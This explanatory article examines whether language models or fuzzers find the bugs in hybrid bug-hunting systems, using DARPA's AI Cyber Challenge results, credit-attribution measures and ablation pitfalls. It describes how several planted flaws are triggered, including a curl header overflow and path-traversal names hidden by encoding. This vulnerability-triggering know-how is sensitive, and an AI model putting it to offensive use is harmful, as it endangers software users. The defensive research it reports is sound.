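# Model or fuzzer: which component finds the bugs in hybrid bug-hunting systems

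## What is a hybrid bug-hunting system?

A hybrid bug-hunting system searches software for security flaws by combining a large language model with older tools that don't contain one. The best known of these is the fuzzer, which runs a program on large numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Static analyzers look for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. Symbolic executors treat the input as unknowns and solve for values that would send the program down a chosen path. Sanitizers are runtime checks that turn hidden errors into visible failures. The term "classical component" covers all of these tools and any other part of the system that does not use a language model.

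The model's role varies from one hybrid system to another. In some, it only writes sample inputs for a fuzzer. In others, it works as an agent, using tools in a loop to read code, try an input, look at the result and try again. A system that finds and patches flaws without human help is called a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Much of the evidence on how such systems find bugs comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition between CRSs that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025.

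### One bug, from source code to crash

One simple flaw from that competition was in curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. The organizers added a few lines to curl that handle X-Powered-By, a header in which a web server can name the software it runs on. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*, their page on the challenge, shows the code. It copies the header's value into a 64-byte buffer with memcpy, a C function that copies exactly the number of bytes specified. The code sets that number to the length of the value the server sent, without capping it at 64, so a 200-character value overwrites 136 bytes of memory beyond the buffer. The organizers classify this as a stack overflow, while daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer, calls it a heap overflow. The developer's label looks right, since the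 buffer belongs to a structure that outlives the function.

A fuzzer produces plain bytes, and a harness is a small program that passes them to the code under test, in this case the header parser. This challenge came with 17 harnesses, and the one that matters here is curl_fuzzer_http. According to Trail of Bits' *How we applied advanced fuzzing techniques to cURL* (2024), a curl harness reads one structured file, makes the matching calls to the library and exits. The file is a series of records, each with a type (16 bits, in the documentation of curl's fuzzing project), a length (32 bits) and some data. Some records hold raw protocol data, such as the server's reply, and others hold settings. The choice of harness limits which bugs a fuzzer can find. With a harness that exercises only curl's buffer queue, for example, the fuzzer will never reach the header parser, however long it runs.

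Fuzzing starts from seeds, which here would be a few ordinary HTTP replies in the record format. The fuzzer takes a seed, flips some bits, overwrites a stretch of bytes or splices in part of another file, and runs the harness on the result. It repeats this, often thousands of times a second. Counters in the compiled program record which branches each run executes. If an altered input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further; otherwise it discards the input. This method is called coverage-guided fuzzing, and the collection of kept inputs is called the corpus.

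The hard part of triggering the curl bug is producing the header's name. The faulty line runs only if the reply contains "X-Powered-By:", and blind mutation is very unlikely to produce those thirteen characters in a row when it gets no feedback for a partial match. Fuzzers have remedies, such as a dictionary of strings taken from the program, but they don't always work. Once the name is in place, making the value too long is much easier, because overwriting a line break joins the next header to this one.

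Even then, the program may not crash. AddressSanitizer, the usual sanitizer for C, places forbidden zones around each block of allocated memory and stops the program when a write lands in one. It does not normally place them between fields inside one structure, so a value of 65 characters may overflow into the neighboring field undetected. A much longer value, or later use of the corrupted field, causes the crash. An input can therefore reach the faulty line without triggering the flaw.

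A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that reproducibly triggers a flaw. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team submitted the input's bytes along with the harness name, the sanitizer and a few build settings. The organizers then ran the bytes through the harness again to see whether it crashed.

The organizers described this bug as easy to trigger, and it is for anyone who reads the new lines of code. Judging by the challenge numbers, though, it is one of the bugs that Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) did not find when they ran fuzzers alone for *SoK*, the fullest analysis of the final.

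### The AI Cyber Challenge and its two totals

Forty-two teams entered AIxCC and seven reached the final in 2025: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (usually shortened to FuzzingBrain), Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

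The systems worked on 53 challenge projects in C and Java, all adapted from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Five had no harness and did not count toward the score. The other 48 came from 24 code repositories, which had 301 harnesses in total. Of these 48 projects, 16 were full scans, in which a system searched a whole code base, and 32 were delta scans, in which it looked for a flaw that a given code change had introduced or exposed. The largest repository, Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines, whereas the changes that carried a planted flaw ran from 163 to 1,407 lines. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han et al., 2025), gives the time limits as twelve hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan.

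DARPA defined a vulnerability as something that allows a crash reachable from a harness. This covers more than ordinary crashes, because Java sanitizers also raise an error when an input manages to, for example, run a system command. The definition still comes from fuzzing. A model that correctly described a flaw in code no harness touched could not produce a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for it, and the organizers replayed every PoV with libFuzzer, a standard fuzzing engine, even if no fuzzer had helped produce it.

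The number of planted vulnerabilities is 63 in some sources and 70 in others. At the prize-giving in August 2025, the program manager, Andrew Carney, gave the total as 70, of which the teams together had found 54, or 77% (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). An editor's note now attached to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63 after a further review, but does not list the seven that were removed. The number found remained 54, so the share rose to 86%. Kim and colleagues still count every team's finds out of 70, whereas Zhang and colleagues use 63 (40 in C and 23 in Java), so their percentages are not directly comparable. DARPA's announcement also uses "63 challenges" to mean 63 vulnerabilities.

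The word "planted" is also slightly imprecise. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that no model could recall them from its training data, but a few were real flaws that turned up while they were building the challenges.

### The steps, and who can do them

Getting from a code base to a confirmed crash takes eight steps: choose a target, write a harness, make seeds, mutate them, reach the suspect code, trigger the flaw, confirm it, and remove duplicates. A model can contribute to nearly all of them.

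A static analyzer such as CodeQL or Infer can help choose targets by marking every memcpy whose length comes from outside the program, but many of those calls will be harmless. A model can read the surrounding code and judge which are worth pursuing, or it can pick out suspicious functions without an analyzer. According to *AIxCC finals* (2025), a sketch of rival teams that the finalist Trail of Bits based on interviews, Theori used Infer to produce thousands of candidates and agents to weed out the false ones.

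People who know the code traditionally write the harnesses. AIxCC mostly supplied them, so its results are limited evidence of how well models write harnesses. Models can write them, though, and SHERPA, one of the tools AIxCC released, generates harnesses for the parts of a program an attacker can reach.

Seeds traditionally come from earlier fuzzing. Five finalists had collected corpora in advance from OSS-Fuzz, GitHub and similar sources, to pair with whichever harnesses they were given. Six also had models make seeds, some at the start, after reading the harness, and some later, when the fuzzer could not get past a check. The model usually wrote a Python script to produce the input instead of writing the input directly. One good reason may be that a script can compute a length field, as in curl's record format, while a model writing raw bytes would have to count them.

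The fuzzer does the mutation, because using a model to make thousands of small changes a second would cost too much. But a model can write the mutation code. Team Atlanta's models wrote mutators and input generators for particular formats. Shellphish built a component called Grammar Guy, in which a model writes a grammar (a set of rules for well-formed inputs) and revises it based on which code fuzzing has not yet covered.

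Ordinary coverage feedback favors inputs that reach any new code, so it leads to the suspect line only by luck. Directed fuzzing steers the search toward a chosen line, for instance by favoring inputs whose runs come closer to it. Concolic execution, a form of symbolic execution that starts from a real run, uses a mathematical solver to find inputs that meet the conditions for reaching the line. A model can read the chain of calls from the harness to the line and write an input that passes each check. For curl, that input is a valid reply containing the right header name.

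A fuzzer tries to trigger a flaw by repeatedly changing inputs that already reach the flawed code. A model can use the type of flaw to work out what input is needed, such as a value longer than 64 bytes to overflow a 64-byte buffer. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish used separate agents for reaching the code and triggering the flaw, and gave them debuggers.

Confirmation is the exception, because only running the input can show that it crashes the program. In Team Atlanta's system, as Kim and colleagues describe it, a verifier replayed each candidate input in a copy of the organizers' environment and checked the exit code, which distinguishes a sanitizer report from a timeout or exhausted memory. In a delta scan, the verifier also ran the input on the old version of the code, because the same crash there would have disqualified the input.

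The remaining task is to group duplicates, since one flaw can yield hundreds of crashing inputs. Systems usually do this by comparing stack traces, the lists of functions active when the program crashed. Theori and FuzzingBrain added a model to assess whether two crashes have the same cause. Grouping mistakes change the number of bugs found. The organizers counted five separate overflows inside one parsing function of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, and systems that compared crashes only by function name could not tell them apart.

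### Two routes to a crash

Zhang and colleagues studied the seven systems mainly through their source code, and at least two security experts reviewed each system. Several of them had built one of the finalists or helped to run the competition, so they knew the systems well but were not impartial. They found that the systems got from code to a PoV in two ways.

In the first route, a fuzzer does the searching and models mainly improve its seeds, and in some systems its grammars and dictionaries too. 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse got their PoVs only this way. In the second route, a model names a suspect location, writes an input to trigger the bug, runs it in the harness, and revises it until something crashes. This search needs the harness and the sanitizer but no fuzzer. Trail of Bits used a variant in which the agent received no list of suspect locations and chose its targets while writing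 inputs.

Five teams used both models and fuzzers, in very different proportions. Team Atlanta and Shellphish reworked much of the fuzzing machinery. FuzzingBrain focused on models and ran plain fuzzers in parallel.

The routes also feed each other. In all five of these systems, inputs from the model's route went to the fuzzers, including those that had failed, on the theory that a near miss might be a few mutations away from a crash. In three of them (Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish), the fuzzers also sent back coverage information, and inputs that had reached a suspect line without triggering a bug went to the agent responsible for triggering it. Kim and colleagues describe a central loop in Team Atlanta's system for C that merges seeds from models and fuzzers, removes the redundant ones and returns the useful ones to the running fuzzers.

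In the curl example, an agent might read the new code and write a reply with an X-Powered-By value of 60 characters, which is too short to cause a crash. A minute after the file enters the corpus, a fuzzer might overwrite a line break, which lengthens the value and crashes the program. The system would log the crash under the fuzzer, even though the fuzzer might never have spelled the header's name by itself. If the fuzzer instead happened on the name first and an agent then padded the value to 500 characters, the system would log the crash under the agent, even though the agent did the easier half of the work.

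A record of which component submitted the crashing input does not show whether models mainly prepare work for fuzzers or find bugs that fuzzers cannot. If models mainly prepare the work, a fuzzer with good enough seeds, or enough time, should find nearly everything the full system finds. If models find bugs that fuzzers cannot, the fuzzer should miss some bugs on any realistic budget, and an agent without a fuzzer should be able to find them. The direct test is an ablation, which means rerunning the system with one component removed. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt this with the finalists' systems, citing the cost, so the evidence has to come from smaller systems and from comparisons such as OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, which tests a fuzzer and a model agent on the same 304 vulnerabilities and runs the two together on the hardest of them.

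## How can credit for a bug be divided between a model and a fuzzer?

There are at least four reasonable ways to divide the credit, and they can give very different answers for the same system. Let F be the fuzzer and M the model with its prompts and tools. For any set S of these components, let v(S) be the number of distinct bugs that S finds and confirms within a fixed time and budget. Then v(F) and v(M) are the totals for the fuzzer alone and the model alone, and v(FM) is the total for the full system. The harness and the sanitizer are present in every case, because both components rely on them to confirm a crash.

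### The four measures

First-finder credit assigns each bug to the component whose input first triggered it. Let c(F) be the number of bugs the fuzzer triggered first and c(M) the number the model triggered first. Every bug has exactly one first finder, so c(F) + c(M) = v(FM), the total number of bugs the two found together. The counts come from the system's log and require no further runs.

Standalone yield is what a component finds by itself, v(F) or v(M).

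A component's leave-one-out loss is the number of bugs the system no longer finds when it runs without that component. The loss is v(FM) − v(F) for the model and v(FM) − v(M) for the fuzzer. Most ablations report this number. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the AI researcher Allen Newell named ablation in 1975 by analogy with studies in biology. A related design, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls add-one-in, starts from a baseline, adds the components one at a time and records the gain at each step.

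The gain at each step depends on the order, and the Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all orders. It comes from the part of game theory that studies how partners should share what they earn together. For a component i in a system of n components, the formula is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of components that come before i in a given order. With only a fuzzer and a model there are two orders, so the formula shrinks to

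φ(F) = ½ [v(F) + v(FM) − v(M)]

φ(M) = ½ [v(M) + v(FM) − v(F)]

*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) explains how three of these measures are related. Standalone yield is what a component adds when it joins first, leave-one-out loss is what it adds when it joins last, and the Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all joining orders. With two components, the Shapley value is the mean of the other two measures.

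The Shapley value is also the only measure with the following four properties. The shares add up to the total, a component that never changes any result gets nothing, and two components that always have the same effect get equal shares. The shares are additive, so a researcher can calculate them separately for C bugs and Java bugs and then add them.

### Ten bugs, four answers

Take an invented system that finds 10 bugs. Its fuzzer alone finds 5 and its model alone finds 4, and 3 bugs are on both lists. That makes 6 different bugs, so the other 4 are joint findings, which the components find together and neither finds alone. Sorted by what it takes to find them, the ten bugs are:

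| What finds the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The fuzzer alone, but not the model alone | 2 |
| The model alone, but not the fuzzer alone | 1 |
| Either one alone (shared) | 3 |
| Only the two together (joint) | 4 |

Suppose also that the fuzzer runs so much faster than the model that it produces the first crash for every shared and joint bug. The four measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Fuzzer | Model | Sum |
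|---|---|---|---|
| First-finder credit | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Standalone yield | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out loss | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

First-finder credit assigns most of this system's bugs to the fuzzer, while the Shapley value divides the credit almost evenly. The first-finder split is also the easiest to change. If the model happened to submit the first crash for all seven shared and joint bugs, it would get credit for eight bugs and the fuzzer for two, even though the system would find the same bugs and neither component's abilities would change. This is a practical problem for the AIxCC finalists, whose fuzzers and agents passed inputs back and forth.

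The leave-one-out losses add up to 11 because each joint bug is lost in both removals and so counts twice, while each shared bug survives both and isn't counted (10 + 4 − 3 = 11). An ablation could therefore correctly show that the system loses 50% of its bugs without the model and 60% without the fuzzer, but these percentages are not shares of a whole.

Add-one-in results need the same care. The fuzzer alone finds 5 bugs and adding the model gains 5 more, so the two look equal. The model alone finds 4 and adding the fuzzer gains 6 more, so the fuzzer looks 50% better than the model. If a paper reports only one order, the choice of order determines which comparison readers see.

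### Which question each number answers

First-finder credit goes to whichever component wrote the file that first crashed the program in a given run. This is useful for debugging a system or checking its logs, but it is weak evidence of what either component could do alone.

A buyer who can afford only one component can use standalone yield to estimate what it will find. Leave-one-out loss is useful to someone who already has both and is thinking of switching one off. The Shapley value is a way to split credit fairly, so that the shares of ten bugs add up to ten and neither component gains from the order in which they are added.

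These measures conflict on real data too. Fréchette and colleagues applied them to a 2014 competition between SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. In the track with hand-made problems, a solver called SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value, but other solvers could solve every problem it solved, so removing it would not have reduced the number of problems solved. In *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016), which compares algorithms for a route-planning puzzle, the algorithm with the lowest standalone performance and the lowest Shapley value made the largest difference when added to all the others.

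Redundancy explains the SparrowToRiss result. Fréchette and colleagues give the extreme case of a portfolio with two identical solvers, where each has a leave-one-out loss of zero even if having one of them is important. A hybrid bug hunter with three fuzzers and two agents could easily have the same problem, since removing one fuzzer might not reduce the number of bugs found if the other two find the same ones.

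The Shapley value also has a weakness, which matters more for the choice between model and fuzzer. It gives the same credit for shared bugs as for joint ones. If all seven of those bugs in the example were shared, the fuzzer alone would find 9 and the model alone 8, so the system would hardly need both. If all seven were joint, the fuzzer alone would find 2 and the model alone 1, so the system would be nearly useless without both. In both cases, the Shapley values are 5.5 for the fuzzer and 4.5 for the model.

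This follows because the Shapley value takes the surplus that a group produces beyond what its smaller groups account for and divides it equally among the group's members, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) notes. Here the surplus is v(FM) − v(F) − v(M) = 1, the 4 joint bugs minus the 3 shared ones, and each component gets half. The equal split is a convention that ignores which component did the harder part. In the curl example, each would get half a bug, even though one has to produce the header's name and the other only has to lengthen the header's value.

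The first table is more useful than any of the four measures for deciding whether models mainly prepare work for fuzzers or find bugs that fuzzers cannot. The model's leave-one-out loss of 5 combines one bug that the model finds alone, and that the fuzzer could not find, with four that are found only when the two work together. In those four cases, the model may have prepared seeds for the fuzzer, or the fuzzer may have prepared inputs for the model. Researchers need a list of which bugs each configuration found, because totals aren't enough to separate these cases.

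They can also measure joint findings directly by running both components with no exchange between them. In the example, that run would find 6 bugs, and the 4 missing ones would be those that required the exchange. *EnFuzz* (2018) used this design with ordinary fuzzers. It ran the same four fuzzer instances on four processor cores, with and without seed sharing, and found that sharing was critical to the group's performance.

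Another approach avoids reruns. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace a finished run backward from the output to each piece of information that contributed to it, then apply the Shapley formula to the agents who supplied those pieces. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than rerunning every combination of agents and ranked their contributions in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81).

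The same idea would suit a fuzzing corpus, because a fuzzer can record which earlier file each new one came from. A crash descended from a model's seed would then count for both components, whichever of them logged it. But a trace covers only what happened, so it can't show whether the fuzzer would have found the same bug an hour later from its own seeds, though a rerun might.

### What can make a removal experiment misleading

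Removing a component sounds simple, but the result depends on several choices that papers don't always report.

An experimenter who removes the model from an AIxCC finalist's system can leave the $50,000 model budget unspent or add it to the $85,000 for computing, which would buy nearly 60% more fuzzing. The first option measures what the model adds to that system, while the second tests whether the money is better spent on the model than on more computing, which is usually the harder test. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a framework for running the AIxCC systems on other projects, records what each system spends on models, so researchers can compare model-aided and traditional methods at the same cost.

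Uncounted preparation time can also skew a comparison between a model and a fuzzer. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers for *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* and found eight that divided computing resources unequally. In four of them, the new method got preparation time that didn't count toward its limit. An agent that spends an hour reading code before the timed run starts would have the same advantage.

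The length of the run can also change the answer. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with an improved version, AFLFast, on an image converter. After 13 hours, AFL had found no crashing inputs and AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. An ablation that stopped at 13 hours would have made the improvement look essential for finding crashes, although much of its effect was to find them sooner. The same mistake could occur under AIxCC's limits of six and twelve hours.

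Leftover seeds are a particular problem when testing hybrid systems. If an experimenter switches off the model but keeps the corpus from an earlier run, the fuzzer still benefits from the inputs the model produced, so the experiment underestimates the model's contribution. Emptying the corpus can overestimate it, since hardly anyone would fuzz a mature project without its public seeds. The fairest comparison keeps the ordinary seeds and removes only those that came from the model, along with everything the fuzzer derived from them.

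A fuzzer's starting seeds can greatly affect its results. Klees and colleagues found that on one program, AFLFast produced more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file but only 24 when it started from a small set of real files, about the same as AFL's 23. Schloegel and colleagues found that the published files for a fuzzer called PolyFuzz contained 58 seeds for it on one target and 39 for a rival. The larger set covered 814 branches in the program before any fuzzing, and the smaller set covered 218. The PolyFuzz team replied that it had given every fuzzer the same benchmark seeds in the original experiments but had not kept them.

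Deleting a component is also a different experiment from replacing it with something simpler. DARWIN, an award-winning fuzzer from 2023, uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose among kinds of mutation. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the algorithm with random choices that changed at regular intervals and found no statistically significant difference. Any benefit may have come from varying the mutations, however they were chosen. A model that writes seeds should be tested the same way. Without the model, the fuzzer might miss the curl bug, but a dictionary of strings taken from the program could supply the header's name with almost no computation. If the dictionary does as well, the system needed a source of strings but not a model.

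*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit by replacing modules of a model agent. It divides the agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and runs all 16 combinations of a tested model and a weak default model across them. The resulting Shapley values measure how much the tested model improves on the weak one in each module, not the full value of the module. The number of runs also grows quickly, because each added module doubles the number of combinations and each combination needs repeated runs.

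Experiments need to be repeated because fuzzers and models both behave randomly. In one pair of runs by Klees and colleagues, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs for a program and AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, the median was 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast.

Chance can also make a bug look like a joint finding when it isn't one. Suppose a bug turns up in half of all runs, whichever components are switched on. If a researcher runs the full system, the fuzzer alone and the model alone once each, there is a one in eight chance that only the full system finds the bug, which would then count as a joint finding.

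Comparing two systems takes more than a few runs of each. With three runs each, the Mann–Whitney test can't show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, even if every run of one system beats every run of the other. Schloegel and colleagues found that 37% of the papers they reviewed used this test and 63% used no statistical test at all. They recommend at least ten runs, but 55% of the papers used fewer in at least one experiment. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023), which re-examines fuzzers based on machine learning, proposes 30 runs.

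Bugs can also hide one another. If a shallow flaw crashes the program on most inputs, a fuzzer rarely gets past it. An agent that has read the code can write an input that avoids the shallow flaw and triggers a deeper one. Without the agent, the system would miss the deeper bug, even though the fuzzer might have found it once someone fixed the first. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) reports that 1,773 of 16,211 bugs, or 11%, caused crashes so often that they impeded further fuzzing. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) concludes that such masking was rare in its experiments, but those used artificial faults and restricted which ones could be in the same program.

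Deduplication software can also hide bugs. *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) describes a fuzzer that discards any crash that reaches no new code, so after recording one bug it can discard others nearby. Other methods overcount bugs. Klees and colleagues found that nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's coverage method had classed as unique. If v(S) counts crashes instead of bugs, every measure calculated from it will contain the same error, probably in favor of the fuzzer, which produces far more crashes.

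The last problem mainly affects the model, whose training data may already include the bug. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on a model-based vulnerability finder, warns that public benchmarks and many reproduced vulnerabilities are probably in the training data of current models. To check for this, *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates vulnerabilities published before each model's training cutoff from those published after it.

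So far, exposure to a bug in training seems to help models less than one might fear. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found that possible exposure in training gave them no measurable advantage. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) likewise found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors on vulnerabilities from after the training date. Both studies, however, had models judge code, and memory could help more when a model can recall a published crashing input. Fuzzers can also benefit from earlier discoveries, because a public corpus may contain an old input that already triggers the bug, or nearly does.

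### The fuzzer, the harness and the sanitizer

Experiments "without the fuzzer" can differ in what they remove. The experimenter might stop only the automatic mutation and let the agent keep running inputs through the harness with the sanitizer on. Or they might also remove the sanitizer, or prevent the agent from running code at all. Only the first setup measures what the fuzzer contributes.

Magma is a benchmark of real bugs put back into current software. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reaching a bug (running the faulty code), triggering it (meeting the conditions for the fault) and detecting it (noticing that something went wrong). In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 bugs and triggered 43. For the other 34, they ran the faulty code but never with the values needed to trigger the bug, and finding those values is one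 place where a model might help.

Sanitizers do most of the detection. Most of the naturally occurring bugs discussed in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) needed AddressSanitizer to detect the memory corruption. An agent depends on it as much as a fuzzer does. If an agent gave curl a 65-character header value that overflowed into a neighboring field unnoticed, it would see no crash and conclude that it should try a longer value. An agent that could only read code couldn't confirm any bug, so removing execution would reduce its score to zero and make the fuzzer look essential, even if mutation had contributed nothing.

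The same choice affects the Shapley values. Suppose we count the invented system's sanitizer and the machinery for running inputs as a third component, without which nobody can confirm any bugs. The third component then gets about 4.8 of the ten bugs, the fuzzer 2.8 and the model 2.3. If we combine the fuzzer and the third component into one classical component, it gets 7.5 and the model gets 2.5. The model's share was 4.5 when the sanitizer was part of the background.

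## How many of the AI Cyber Challenge bugs could a fuzzer find alone?

Fuzzers running without a language model found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 54%, when Zhang and colleagues tested them separately from the competition. The competing systems found 22 that these fuzzers missed, and neither group found the other 7. So more than half of the planted vulnerabilities did not need a model, at least once the fuzzer had the right harness. It is harder to say how many of the 22 needed one, because the teams had added much more than models to their fuzzers.

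### The reference run

Zhang and colleagues fuzzed only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and the fuzzers on those cores shared their corpora during each run. The researchers did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

The whole experiment used 8,906 CPU-hours. A full-length run on one harness takes 96 CPU-hours (16 cores for six hours), so the total equals about 93 such runs. At an assumed ten cents per CPU-hour, the experiment would cost about $890, roughly 1% of the $85,000 that each team could spend on cloud computing. But the teams also had to pay for patching and for searching harnesses where they found no bugs.

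The results differ sharply between the two languages:

| Outcome | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fuzzers found it | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| At least one team found it, but the fuzzers didn't | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Nobody found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All planted vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |

DARPA credited the teams with finding 54 planted vulnerabilities. The fuzzers missed 22 of these, so they must have found the other 32. Fuzzers alone could therefore have supplied 59% of the teams' finds. The fuzzers also found two flaws that no team did.

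Both sides of this comparison pool several attempts. Pooling makes the fuzzers look better than they would in a single run, because a flaw that one run has a one in three chance of finding will be found by at least one of three runs about 70% of the time. The teams' total pools seven different systems, none of which found more than 16 of the 22.

### Why the fuzzers did better in C

The fuzzers found 75% of the C flaws and 17% of the Java flaws. Part of this gap comes from the organizers' choices. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd together contain 21 of the 40 C flaws. According to their notes, the organizers meant the challenges in these projects to test patching and deduplication, not to be hard to trigger. If the fuzzers found all 21, they found only 9 of the other 19 C flaws (47%), which is still a much higher rate than in Java.

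Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why Java was harder. One is that the Java programs expect inputs with more internal meaning, such as XML. A fuzzer that changes random bytes in an XML file will usually break a tag, and the parser will reject the file before it reaches the flaw.

Many of the Java flaws waste time or memory instead of corrupting anything. By the organizers' classifications, at least 10 of the 23 are of this kind, including infinite loops and regular expressions that take extremely long on certain strings. Coverage feedback is a poor guide to them, since a loop that runs a million times executes much the same code as one that runs a hundred times. A fuzzer also has time for fewer attempts when inputs are slow to run.

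The remaining reason is that OSS-Fuzz's default seeds for Java are lower quality. With a better starting corpus, the same fuzzers might have found more than four Java flaws without any model, but the reference run had no access to the private corpora that some teams had collected.

Even the overall figure of 54% depends heavily on the mix of flaws that the organizers planted. It is probably too high for a mature project that OSS-Fuzz has been testing for years, because fuzzers have already had the chance to find the easy bugs there, whereas the planted flaws were new. The reference run also covered only harnesses with planted flaws, so it cannot show whether fuzzers would have found the 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities that the teams discovered.

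### What the 22 flaws have in common

Fifteen of the 22 bugs came from delta scans, in which the systems examine a code change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems used the change as a hint, reading the new code and writing an input to trigger the flaw directly. In one of their examples, the X-Powered-By overflow in curl, the program reaches the flawed code through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to call next. The competing systems worked out this route even though a simple list of which function calls which does not show it.

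The hint may well have helped, but the count of 15 is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because the fuzzers did worse on delta scans. The study's examples suggest that the five Java flaws nobody found were all in full scans. If so, the fuzzers missed 17 of the 30 delta-scan flaws and 12 of the 33 full-scan flaws, and the teams found 15 of those 17 and 7 of those 12. The fuzzers did better on full scans partly because those scans contained 15 of the 21 flaws in the easy C projects. The teams did do better with the hint, but a single troublesome harness in pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, seems to account for most or all of the five full-scan flaws they missed.

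The hint's effect is also hard to separate from that of the other difficulties. At least nine of the 15 delta-scan flaws are in Java, and all nine also required a complicated file format or some transformation of the input. A model might have found them because the hint narrowed the search, because the model could write the right input, or for both reasons.

#### Directed fuzzing

Directed fuzzing is a classical technique that can also use a code change as a hint, so it seems well suited to delta scans. Two teams built it. Team Atlanta measured how close each input came to the target, and 42-b3yond-6ug used program slicing, which identifies the parts of a program that can affect a given line, so that its fuzzer collected feedback only on paths leading to that line. Zhang and colleagues found that these two teams discovered no delta-scan bugs that the teams without directed fuzzing had missed.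 They take this as evidence that the models' reasoning led to the success on delta scans.

The result shows that the field as a whole would have lost no delta-scan bugs without directed fuzzing, but directed fuzzing may still have found some of them. A directed fuzzer could have triggered ten of the 15 flaws by itself and added nothing unique if another team's model also found those ten. Leave-one-out loss has the same redundancy problem. Giving the reference fuzzers the code changes and a directed mode would directly test how much of the advantage comes from the hint alone.

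#### Input formats

Some of the flaws require an input in a strict format. One is a null-pointer error in curl's handler for a protocol that the organizers invented. To reach it, an input must follow the record format of curl's harness and use the new protocol correctly. No existing corpus could help with the protocol, since nobody had used it before.

In the pdfbox example, the input has to be a valid PDF containing an XFA form, which is written in XML. In Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, the input has to be a spreadsheet that makes the program send a request to an address the attacker chooses. A model can learn the file format's rules from the source code, or may already have learned them in training if the format is common, like PDF. It can then write a script that builds a valid file.

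#### Encodings, compression and other constraints

In other cases, the program transforms or checks the input before it reaches the flaw. Two flaws in Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, allow a file to be unpacked outside its intended folder. Attackers usually do this by putting "../" in the file's name, so programs clean names before using them. Judging by the correct fixes, the planted code cleaned the name before decoding it. An attacker could therefore hide the dots and slashes with URL encoding in one case and unusual Unicode characters in the other, and decoding would restore them after the cleaning.

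This is hard for a fuzzer, which has to produce the encoded sequence inside an otherwise valid archive and gets little or no feedback for producing half of the sequence. A person or model that notices the two steps are in the wrong order can write the name almost immediately.

One flaw in pdfbox is in code that handles data after zlib decompression. Changing one byte of the compressed data usually garbles what follows or makes the checksum fail, so mutation breaks the input more often than it improves it. A script can avoid this by writing the harmful content and then compressing it. The other examples include regular expressions, file paths disguised with symbolic links, and checks that accept an input only if it satisfies a mathematical condition.

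Zhang and colleagues describe the invented curl protocol and one Commons Compress flaw, a command injection behind a mathematical guard, as backdoors in the style of a hacking contest, marked with a "flag" string. Compression and awkward file formats are common in real code, but accidental bugs rarely sit behind an equation that someone wrote to keep people out, so the models' lead on these two flaws may not carry over to ordinary software.

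### The seven that nobody found

Two of the seven are in curl. Like the flaw the teams did find, they are null-pointer errors in protocol handlers that the organizers made up. In one, the input has to satisfy a series of XOR and bit-shift calculations. In the other, the attacker has to encrypt a message with AES and encode it in Base64. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' errors accumulated over the steps, and one wrong step makes the whole input useless. They suggest having tools check the intermediate results. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which describes a later system from one of the finalist teams, reports that the system found both flaws.

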